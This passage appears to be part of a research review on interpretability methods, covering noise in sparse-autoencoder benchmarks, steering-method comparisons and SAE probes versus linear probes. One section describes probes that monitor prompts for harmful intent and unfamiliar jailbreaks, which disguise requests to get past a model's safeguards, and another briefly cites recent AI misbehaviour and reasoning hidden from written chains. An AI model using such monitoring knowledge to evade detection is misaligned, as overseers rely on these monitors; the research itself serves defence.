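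The second group was a harder test and closer to what happens when researchers publish small variants. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used, from one to four. Each version had three training seeds, which gave 12 SAEs and, after a warm-up period, 108 scores per metric. Chanin then split the variation in these scores by source:

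variant's share = V(variant) / (V(variant) + V(seed) + V(checkpoint))

V(variant) is the variance between the versions' average scores. V(seed) is the variance between training seeds of one version, and V(checkpoint) is the variance between checkpoints of one training run. In simulations with only noise, the variant's share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

Only seven of the 34 metrics passed that mark, counting each setting as a separate metric. Three of the seven measure how closely the SAE reconstructs activations, and a fourth is the share of latents that still fire. The other three are sae-probes with one latent and with five, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. For one-latent sparse probing, the variant accounted for 5 per cent of the variation, the training seed for 71 per cent and the checkpoint for 24 per cent. If a researcher trained each version once, the differences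 between their scores on this metric would mostly come from the seeds.

Nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, had a different winner for each of the three seeds. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it looks, because random winners would produce more such metrics. The probability of three different winners would be 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5 per cent, which gives about 13 metrics out of 34. Chanin acknowledges that the count of nine is only an illustration, and the variance shares are better evidence.

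When the variant's share is low, the metric may be too noisy or the four versions may be almost equally good, and the audit cannot fully separate these explanations. The versions ranked in the same order on reconstruction for all three seeds, so they do differ in some way, but this does not show that some have better latents. The variant's share also looks smaller because some of the variation between checkpoints is real improvement during training. Whichever explanation is right, a single training run of each version could not have shown which was best on most of these metrics.

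### What remains of Matryoshka's lead

Matryoshka led on five of SAEBench's eight metrics, but Chanin recommends that researchers stop using two of the five, SCR and TPP. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* relied on both to show that the design isolates concepts better than its rivals, so without them the design loses some of its main evidence.

In the results of Ghosh and colleagues, Matryoshka leads BatchTopK by 0.105 on SCR. This is well above the minimum reliable difference of 0.043 that Chanin's figures imply for a public SAE of the same size with 20 latents switched off, so the main problem is not scoring noise but whether a higher SCR score means a better SAE. Given the positive correlation at small settings, the lead is some evidence for Matryoshka, though weak. TPP provides less evidence, since its score with 10 latents had no relation to the true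 features.

RAVEL did better in the audit, but Matryoshka's lead on that benchmark has not held up. In Ghosh and colleagues' results, Matryoshka scored below BatchTopK by about three times the minimum reliable difference. Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on sparse probing barely exceeds the minimum reliable difference, and ReLU matched Matryoshka there.

The strongest remaining evidence from language models is on absorption. Matryoshka's absorption rate was at most about a tenth of BatchTopK's in both the original study and the tests by Ghosh and colleagues. Chanin, who helped develop the absorption metric, did not audit it, so nobody has published a comparable noise estimate for it. But noise is unlikely to explain such large gaps in two separate studies. The larger uncertainty is whether results from a test based on first letters generalize to other concepts.

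Synthetic evidence also favours Matryoshka. Matryoshka won the comparison by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which used the true features directly, so the faults in SCR and TPP do not affect it. The result may, however, depend on the hierarchy built into the data.

The audit weakens the claims for Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK much less, because those claims rested mainly on reconstruction, where the audit found the clearest signal.

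### Why the winner looks better than it is

Noise does more harm when researchers compare many variants and keep the best. Suppose they score n variants once each. The variants' true quality varies with a standard deviation of τ, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of s. The observed scores then vary with a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²), and the expected lead of the top scorer over the average is

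apparent lead = e(n) × √(τ² + s²)

Here e(n) is how many standard deviations the highest of n normally distributed values lies above their mean on average. It is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Only part of the lead is real:

real share = τ² / (τ² + s²)

This is the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. The rest is luck, which on average would disappear if the researchers scored the winner again.

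Suppose ten variants have τ = 0.003 and s = 0.009. The observed standard deviation is √(0.000009 + 0.000081), or about 0.0095. Multiplying by 1.54 gives the top scorer an apparent lead of about 0.015 over the average variant. True differences account for 0.000009/0.00009, or one-tenth, of the observed variance, so the real lead is only about 0.0015. The truly best variant would lead by 1.54 × 0.003, or about 0.0046, so choosing the top scorer captures about a third of the available improvement.

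s is Chanin's estimate for one-latent sparse probing, but τ is invented, since nobody knows how much small variants differ in true quality. The calculation assumes that true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, and that every variant has the same amount of noise. It ignores variation between training runs, and including that variation would make the real share smaller. A real share of one-tenth is not extreme, because Chanin's four Matryoshka versions accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation on this metric.

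With less noise, the winner's reported lead is more accurate, and the winner is more likely to be a good variant. The next table shows both effects for the same ten variants.

| Noise in each variant's score | Apparent lead | Real share | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 (one score) | 0.015 | 10% | 0.0015 |
| 0.004 (average of five scores) | 0.008 | 36% | 0.0028 |
| 0.001 (a metric as steady as sae-probes) | 0.005 | 90% | 0.0044 |

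A paper that used the steadiest metric would report the smallest apparent lead, but its variant would have the largest real one. The same bias arises if ten groups each test one variant and only the group with the highest score publishes, even though no group did anything wrong.

### Gains too small to detect

The calculation also supports the case for small variants, because the winner in the illustration is, on average, slightly better than the rest. Suppose the next ten variants start from that winner, and the new changes are as likely to help as to harm. After ten such rounds, the papers would have reported leads that add up to about 0.15. Sceptics would be right that nine-tenths of this progress was an illusion, but the method would still have improved by about 0.015.

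No single round could show this gain reliably, but comparing the last design directly with the first might. A gap of 0.015 is still too small to detect reliably with single scores from one-latent sparse probing, but it is almost four times the minimum reliable difference for sae-probes. This is one reason to compare a new variant with a much older design as well as its immediate predecessor.

Noise can also hide a real improvement. If a change truly adds 0.003 and s is 0.009, the improved SAE will score lower than the old one in about 41 per cent of single comparisons. A researcher who tested the change once would then probably drop it. To bring the minimum reliable difference down to 0.003, the researcher would have to score each SAE about 70 times:

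(2.77 × 0.009 / 0.003)² ≈ 69

Chanin reports that one sparse-probing evaluation takes 20 to 40 minutes on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. Scoring both SAEs 69 times would take 46 to 92 hours, and the results still wouldn't show how other training runs of the same designs would score. A metric with an s of 0.001 would need only about one score per SAE. Better benchmarks could therefore help researchers detect small improvements more than extra repetitions of the existing ones would. Chanin suggests using more datasets, making the classifiers more reliable, and choosing latents by a reproducible method instead of at random.

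However, an undetected gain is not evidence of progress. Until someone measures it, a real improvement of 0.003 looks the same as no improvement. The audit therefore weakens both claims that a small variant is redundant and claims that it is better.

### The audit's limits and its effect so far

Chanin did the audit alone. Its training tests used only one language model, Gemma 2 2B, and the comparison between BatchTopK and Matryoshka had only one seed per SAE. The tests with known features used artificial versions of the metrics, which may behave differently from the originals. A mistake in running the benchmark is unlikely to explain the results, since Chanin's scores for one public SAE were within 0.012 of the published ones on every metric checked except SCR with 500 latents. A metric can pass the audit without being a good measure of usefulness. RAVEL's scores, for example, are steady,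 but Chanin had no known features to compare them with.

A comparison from the same month shows why the choice of metric matters. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested two new designs against TopK and AbsTopK on Pythia-160M. TopK did well on SCR, but one of the new designs beat it on TPP. The paper suggested that SCR may favour TopK because a zero in a TopK SAE clearly means that a concept is absent. It also described the differences in sparse probing as marginal.

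Other researchers have continued to use the two metrics. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) used SCR in August, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) used both SCR and TPP in November.

Some recent work has been more careful. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compared a new variant with the ReLU SAE it started from on eight probing tasks. Every difference was within 0.3 percentage points, and the averages were 93.71 and 93.69 per cent. The paper treated the differences as comparable to seed noise and claimed only that the variant's better reconstruction had not harmed probing, not that the variant was more interpretable. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a new design called BeFOND on language-model activations. Chanin was a co-author, and the main comparisons used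 the larger collection of probing tasks and RAVEL's disentanglement score, the two measures outside reconstruction that had best separated similar SAEs in the audit.

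## Independent comparisons of steering methods

Steering methods have no common score like reconstruction fidelity, and their developers have mostly tested them on different behaviours, datasets and models. In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues) provided the first large shared test. It compared steering methods with each other, with prompting and with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

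### AxBench

The benchmark covers two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer, each a short description of an SAE latent. For each concept, methods that need training data get 72 responses that express it and 72 that do not. The steered model then answers ten everyday instructions at 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues choose the best strength using five instructions and report the score on the other five.

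The language model GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score 0. A fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept therefore scores 0, as does one that repeats the concept but ignores the question.

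Prompts written by a language model for each concept scored highest, averaging 0.894 over the four layers. Three fine-tuning methods scored between 0.615 and 0.741, ReFT-r1 scored 0.543, difference in means 0.239 and SAE latents 0.165. Difference in means was the only simple steering vector that beat SAE latents, as LAT, PCA and probe weights scored between 0.098 and 0.127. Probe weights were among the best at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, which supports the earlier argument against steering with them.

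AxBench is not fully independent, because Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in the same paper and some of them later worked on RePS and HyperSteer. But they had no obvious reason to favour prompting over their own method.

The judge is about as reliable as a human rater. Five people each rated 30 steered answers, and their ratings correlated 0.58 with the judge's and 0.57 with one another's. Correlations this low mean that the rating of any single answer is unreliable, but averaging over hundreds of concepts removes much of the random error. Averaging does not remove any bias the judge might have towards one kind of method.

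Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs scored low partly because their latents were poorly described. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling latents with tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength for each match. On several forums, SAE steering then came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but still trailed prompting.

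This shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user picks. In addition, LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, not the new ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so they were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them as well.

### Later methods that passed prompting

Later papers used AxBench to compare new methods with prompting. The table gives scores at layer 20, all for concepts included in the trained methods' training data. Some methods also act at other layers.

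| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

HyperSteer only slightly outperforms prompting on concepts it saw in training, and it does worse on concepts it did not see, scoring 0.608 and 0.934 against 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting.

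*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that FLAS did better on new concepts, scoring 1.015 on the smaller model and 1.113 on the larger one. The lead on the larger model is only 0.022, and the 95 per cent interval for the smaller model's score ran from 0.968 to 1.060, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. FLAS also needs a lot of data. Jin and colleagues trained it on 16,000 concepts, and on the smaller model it did not outperform prompting when trained on 1,900 or fewer.

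A-PSR is the version of PSR that acts at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained it to reproduce the changes that a steering prompt causes in the model's activations. Their results also show how much each part of the design contributed on Gemma 2 9B:

- A single trained vector at one layer, optimised on the text the model should write, scored 0.633.
- Training that vector to match the prompted activations instead raised the score to 0.903.
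- Using such vectors at every layer raised it to 1.053.
- Adding the gate, which varies the strength from token to token, raised it to 1.120.

The gate therefore added the least to A-PSR's lead over ReFT-r1, most of which comes from the training target and the number of layers. In the eight matched comparisons on AxBench, the gate's effect ranged from −0.10 to +0.11. It helped more in steering single layers towards personality traits, so it is not redundant.

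ReFT-r1 adds a mechanism to the plain trained vector that ties the steering strength in training to how strongly the text already expresses the concept. The plain vector scored 0.504 and 0.633 on the two models, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 and 0.630. The mechanism made no measurable difference to steering, though it also lets ReFT-r1 detect concepts.

Heyman and Vandeputte found that A-PSR beat prompting because it expressed the concepts more strongly, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant. AxBench's score allows stronger concept expression to make up for lower relevance, and setting a minimum standard for quality does not solve the problem. When *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* raised the minimum fluency and relevance from 1.4 to 1.5, PCA's average gain over the unsteered model rose from 96 to 119 per cent, because the stricter rule removed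 concepts that PCA handled badly. At a minimum of 1.7, no concept passed for every method.

AxBench's choice of concepts is another weakness, because they come from descriptions of SAE latents. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that these descriptions are often very specific and are not organised by subject or level of detail. A method that scores well on them may not do as well at steering broad behaviours such as honesty.

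### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues measured a wider range of steering's side effects with SteerScope, a set of 15 metrics they published in October 2026. They tested 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning on the same two Gemma 2 models. One metric is the judge's rating of concept expression. Eleven cover side effects, including relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, harmful answers and needless refusals. The other three measure how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training data.

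To combine the side effects, they divide the loss on each metric by the length of its scale and average the results:

composite side effect = (1/11) Σ (unsteered score − steered score) / scale length

For metrics where a lower score is better, they reverse the subtraction. A composite of 0.10 means the model's scores worsened by an average of 10 per cent of each metric's scale.

No steering method expressed concepts more strongly than the prompts written by a language model without a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, for example, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. For most methods with adjustable strength, side effects grew as concept expression increased.

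The result shows only that no steering method produced more of the concept than prompting while also doing less damage. A user who wants as much of the concept as possible, and accepts the damage, could still prefer A-PSR.

Equal weighting is debatable. Losing half a point of relevance on the two-point scale adds only about 0.023 to the composite, although a user would probably notice that loss more than a small change in a bias score. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, in 99.8 per cent of draws for the smaller model and 99.9 per cent for the larger one, no rival beat prompting on both counts. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figures dropped to 89 and 92 per cent. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting on both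 counts.

### Large steps and small ones

SteerScope also included a smaller test with 50 concepts and 20 English instructions per concept. The table shows changes from the unsteered model, where "overall" is the AxBench score.

| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Fluency loss, 2B | Overall gain, 2B | Overall gain, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
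| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| LLM-written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1.03 |

The improvements from difference in means to ReFT-r1 and from ReFT-r1 to A-PSR are large. On the smaller model, relevance fell by about 0.84 points for each point gained on concept with difference in means, 0.47 with ReFT-r1, 0.37 with A-PSR and only 0.12 with the prompt. These ratios depend on the steering strength, which Yang and colleagues set for each method to the value that gave the best overall score.

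The gaps between HyperSteer, RePS and FLAS are much smaller, and the three methods rank differently on the two models. This test gives no good reason to prefer one of them on quality alone, although HyperSteer and FLAS have the practical advantage of working from a description.

A-PSR leads partly because it acts at all layers of the model. Yang and colleagues ran every single-layer method at layer 20, and LoRA acts at four layers. S-PSR, the single-layer version of PSR, gained 0.32 overall on the smaller model, compared with 0.95 for A-PSR. The choice of layer 20 may also have hurt the single-layer methods. In AxBench, difference in means scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model but 0.178 at layer 20, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10 but 0.509 at layer 20.

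Difference in means, the simplest variant, easily beat four of the newest, all from 2026, on both models. Spherical Steering, which rotates activations, raised the overall score by 0.05 on one model and 0.02 on the other. HiDRA raised it by 0.04 and 0.12, and ODESteer by 0.03 and 0.04. AUSteer, which picks individual components to steer, scored slightly below no steering. For comparison, a control vector built from randomly shuffled labels changed the score by −0.01 and 0.03.

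This evidence is not enough to call these methods redundant. Yang and colleagues tried many strengths for each method, but they kept other settings, such as HiDRA's projection size, the same on both models. Some of the methods may also suit other tasks. ODESteer, for example, targets a single attribute for which the user has matching examples. Still, anyone using one of these methods to steer towards arbitrary concepts should first check that it beats difference in means.

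Yang and colleagues conclude that trained interventions generally offer better trade-offs than untrained ones. The type of training also seems to matter. Linear probes and ODESteer, which train a classifier to separate examples, did badly on the smaller model. ReFT-r1, RePS, HyperSteer, FLAS and both versions of PSR learn from what the model should write or from how a prompt changes its activations. All six beat difference in means on both models.

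Among untrained vectors, difference in means has the most consistent record. It beat LAT, PCA and probe weights in AxBench and on both models in SteerScope. Im and Li compared it with two PCA-based vectors and a classifier's weights on seven behaviours, including corrigibility and refusal, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On every behaviour, difference in means gave the desired answer the highest average probability, 6 to 25 percentage points above the next best method. SteerScope took its concepts and scoring from AxBench, so those two results are not independent. Im and Li used different behaviours, data and scores, which makes it less likely that the ranking is an accident of one benchmark.

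### Reliability and safety

Steering can have worse side effects on inputs that differ from the examples used to build it. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples and then gave the model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With most methods, Gemma 2 2B still expressed the concept about as strongly as it had in English. But 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English reduced relevance more in the other languages, and nine reduced fluency more. Difference in means kept 46 per cent of its overall gain and ReFT-r1 kept 66 per cent, while A-PSR kept 92 per cent and the LLM-written prompt kept all of it. On the larger model, A-PSR and the prompt both kept about 95 per cent.

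FaithSteer-BENCH, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, tests whether steering still works and preserves the model's abilities when conditions change, but it tests each method at only one steering strength. A method that passes at that strength could still fail at the higher strength a user needs for a stronger effect.

SteeringSafety, by Siu and colleagues, covers unintended effects between nine aspects of safety. Yang and colleagues cite it among the evidence that steering one concept can accidentally change others. SteerScope's own results suggest that a general quality score would miss some of these changes. On the larger model, the methods ranked in a fairly similar order for most side effects, but needless refusals correlated weakly or even negatively with most of the others. A developer therefore cannot infer from good fluency and knowledge scores that a steered model still answers harmless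 questions.

### Image models

Images allow a cleaner test, because researchers can add a known change to a picture and check whether steering undoes it. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compared ways of finding a concept's direction in three image models. They then removed the part of each activation along that direction.

On photographs of faces, they removed attributes such as smiling and checked whether a classifier could still tell men from women. For the image model DINOv2, removing an attribute with difference in means lowered the classifier's accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points on faces that did not have the attribute. With the weights of a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, the loss was only 0.02 points. The difference-in-means vectors for separate attributes were very similar, probably because many of the attributes occur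 together, so removing one also removed information about others, including gender.

The classifier's direction may have done little damage because it removed little of the attribute. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested removal separately by adding watermarks to pictures. In one test, the image model SigLIP mistook watermarked cats for huskies. Difference in means recovered 89 per cent of the lost accuracy and LAT 96 per cent, but the support vector machine only 61 per cent. In a second test, the figures were 81, 85 and 31 per cent.

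LAT did well here because each watermarked picture was paired with the same picture without the watermark. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, matched pairs differ in little except the concept. On pictures with added noise or blur, LAT reduced the classifier's accuracy. Even the best method for noise, PCA, recovered only about 7 per cent of the lost accuracy.

The benchmark also contains a clear case of mathematical duplication. FastCAV takes the average of the positive examples and subtracts the average of all examples. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, this gives

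μ₊ − (μ₊ + μ₋)/2 = (μ₊ − μ₋)/2

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two groups' averages. The result points in the same direction as the difference in means, and after scaling to length one it is the same vector. PatCAV divides the covariance between activations and labels by the variance of the labels. With equal groups the covariance is (μ₊ − μ₋)/4 and the variance is 1/4, which again gives μ₊ − μ₋. The published scores for all three methods are identical. FastCAV and PatCAV may still improve on the classifiers they were meant to replace, but a user who already has a difference in means gains nothing from either.

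### Methods that changed rank

FLAS changed rank the most among the leading language-model methods. It was ahead of both A-PSR and prompting in the scores its authors reported, but behind both in SteerScope. The amount of training data probably explains much of this change. Yang and colleagues trained FLAS on 500 concepts, and in its own paper it still trailed prompting when trained on 1,900. FLAS may therefore be a real improvement only for someone who can train it on thousands of concepts.

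How A-PSR compares with prompting also depends on the amount of data. With the full 144 examples per concept, A-PSR scored higher overall than prompting on both models. In a separate SteerScope test with only 24 examples, prompting gained more than A-PSR on both the smaller model (0.79 vs. 0.63) and the larger one (1.06 vs. 0.91). The two tests used different settings, so the amount of data may not be the only cause, but prompting has the advantage of needing no examples.

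SSV, a vector trained directly on the model's output, came last in AxBench, with a score of 0.001 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. In SteerScope's English test, it gained 0.36 on the same model and layer, more than difference in means did, but only 0.06 on the larger model. The two benchmarks used different training data, and Wu and colleagues found SSV hard to use when they fixed the vector's length. A method's last place in one benchmark can therefore depend as much on how researchers ran it as on the method itself.

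### The case for steering

Supporters of steering can reply that users can adjust the strength of a steering vector in small steps, which they can't do with a prompt. Yang and colleagues agree that this gives access to stronger effects than their LLM-written prompts produced. On the smaller model, A-PSR's concept gain was 1.31, well above the prompt's 0.96.

On the larger model, this advantage is less clear. SteerScope also tested a fixed one-sentence instruction to include the concept even where it made no sense. This instruction raised concept expression by 1.45 points, more than any steering method at its selected strength, but lowered relevance by 0.51. A-PSR raised concept expression by nearly as much, 1.41 points, and lowered relevance by only 0.20.

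Prompting may become harder to beat as models improve. Its AxBench score rose from 0.731 on the smaller model to 1.075 on the larger one at layer 20. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and neither benchmark tested a frontier model. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. This training explains why prompts work so well, but it does not matter to a user who only wants the result.

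Some tests outside AxBench favour steering. Morise used SAE latents to make Gemma 2 9B ask particular kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Steering beat a prompt on five of the seven kinds, but the steering scores were the best from a range of strengths and settings, which gave steering more chances to do well. Heyman and Vandeputte made a fairer comparison on personality traits by adjusting A-PSR's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. A-PSR then expressed the traits more strongly on all three models, though by about one point out of 100 on two of them.

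The strongest practical argument for steering is that users can combine it with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte gave four models instructions about the format of their answers, such as how many sections to include. With prompting alone, compliance was 62 to 86 per cent. Adding S-PSR raised it to 83 to 93 per cent, while coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100. Even adding a plain trained vector at one layer raised compliance on every model, to 74 to 92 per cent.

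## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

On AxBench, prompting and a simple difference in means both steered models better than SAE latents did. SAEs face a similar challenge in their main use, reading a model's activations. If a simpler tool detects concepts better than every SAE design, small gains between designs are of little use for detecting concepts.

### Probing with and without an autoencoder

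The simplest alternative is a linear probe, here logistic regression directly on the activation. An SAE probe first converts the activation into latents, keeps the k latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, and fits a logistic regression to those.

Researchers had good reason to expect SAE probes to outperform linear probes on raw activations when data are scarce. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so a linear probe on it has 2,304 weights and can easily fit chance patterns in fifty labelled examples. A probe on 16 SAE latents has only 16 weights. If those latents correspond to real concepts, the probe should also be less affected by wrong labels and by patterns that hold only in the training data.

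Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 classification datasets. They used four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Logistic regression beat the SAE probes under all four conditions, on average across the datasets.

SAE probes won on some individual datasets, but this is weak evidence for them. If a worse method has a 10 per cent chance of coming out ahead on any one dataset by luck, it will win on about 11 of 113 datasets. Users need to know beforehand when an SAE probe will help. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes improved ensembles, which combine several methods, and found no consistent gain over ensembles made only of simpler methods.

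One likely reason is that counting a linear probe's weights overstates how easily it overfits. Standard logistic regression penalises large weights, which already limits how far it can fit chance patterns in the training data.

The researchers had hoped for a different result, and an earlier post of theirs had been more favourable to SAEs. Their follow-up, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers had worked hard enough on the baseline. It also warns that newer designs' better reconstruction may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. A paper that compares a new variant only with older SAEs cannot reveal whether its improvement would disappear in this way, because it has no non-SAE baseline.

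### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to safety work, training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Some prompts were jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. The hardest test used kinds of jailbreaks that were missing from the training data. A real monitor also has to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks, since attackers keep inventing new disguises.

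Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent did much worse and could not even fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few interpretable latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

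A further test helps to explain the failure. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, ĥ = Dz + c, instead of the real activation. If such a probe has weights w, then

w · ĥ = (Dᵀw) · z + w · c

so it is equivalent to a linear probe that can use every latent. It was still significantly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. The small number of latents therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the SAE must have discarded some information about harmful intent. Better reconstruction could in principle recover some of that information, so this result leaves a little room for a better variant to help. But it could at best bring the SAE level with a probe that costs almost nothing to train.

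The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority for now. Seven of the post's eight authors had worked on the Gated SAE, so they had no obvious motive to play down SAEs. The two negative results are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction too, though for other reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to decompose models fully into interpretable parts, but over the past year has shifted its focus to work that can help safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehaviour by AI systems and the growing share of models' thinking that never appears in their written reasoning, neither of which is a finding against SAEs.

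### Autoencoders with random parts

Another kind of simple baseline is an SAE that has been prevented from learning properly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three of these:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
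- In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide what each latent responds to stay random, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

They applied these restrictions to BatchTopK, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, and also used Llama 3 8B. Their main result is that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones; 0.69 against 0.72 for one-latent sparse probing; and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing (the RAVEL test).

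These comparisons favor the random baselines because they use whichever restricted SAE did best on each metric. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. With a fully frozen decoder, BatchTopK scored only about 0.55 on editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let r be a latent's starting direction and f a real feature at right angles to it, both of length one. The direction

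d = 0.8r + 0.6f

also has length one, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it. Its similarity with the real feature is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that it has almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given feature, which is correct, but a latent does not need to be that close to be useful.

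They also tried stricter limits on a BatchTopK SAE. The table's second column gives the highest similarity a latent could reach with a feature at right angles to its starting direction.

| Decoder directions | Possible similarity with a feature | Variance explained | One-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| At least 0.95 from start | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
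| At least 0.90 from start | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| At least 0.80 from start | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Reconstruction and editing both improve sharply once the directions can move a little, so the editing score does respond to learning. However, it stops rising well before the directions are fully trained. One-latent probing barely changes until the last step.

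The study's statistics support a weaker claim than "match". In 30 comparisons with three seeds each, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at one-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Probing with five latents also distinguishes fully trained SAEs from restricted ones better than probing with one. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.849 and its best restricted version scored 0.797. That gap is over four times the minimum reliable difference of 0.012 that Chanin found for this metric.

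The random baselines are still a serious problem for claims about small variants. On one-latent probing, the trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs differed by 0.017, and giving BatchTopK random directions lowered its score by only 0.029 with the better way of drawing them. If a metric barely changes when the dictionary is random, a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 on it is very weak evidence that a new variant has learned better features.

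In the same study, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them present at a time. They gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did almost as badly. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three between 7 and 9 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

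This ranking conflicts with SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka found the best features. The artificial features in the new test were independent of one another, so Matryoshka had no hierarchy to exploit. TopK's advantage did not hold on real activations, where its restricted versions again came close to the trained one. The main tests on real activations did not include Matryoshka, the design with the best record on absorption, so it is unknown whether it would beat its random versions by a wider margin.

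### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If SAEs recovered the features a model really uses, two training runs on the same data should find roughly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. ReLU SAEs were more stable across seeds than the newer TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

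The overlap varies with the model and the SAE, and is often below 50 per cent according to Barez and colleagues. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. Broad groups of related features are more stable than single latents.

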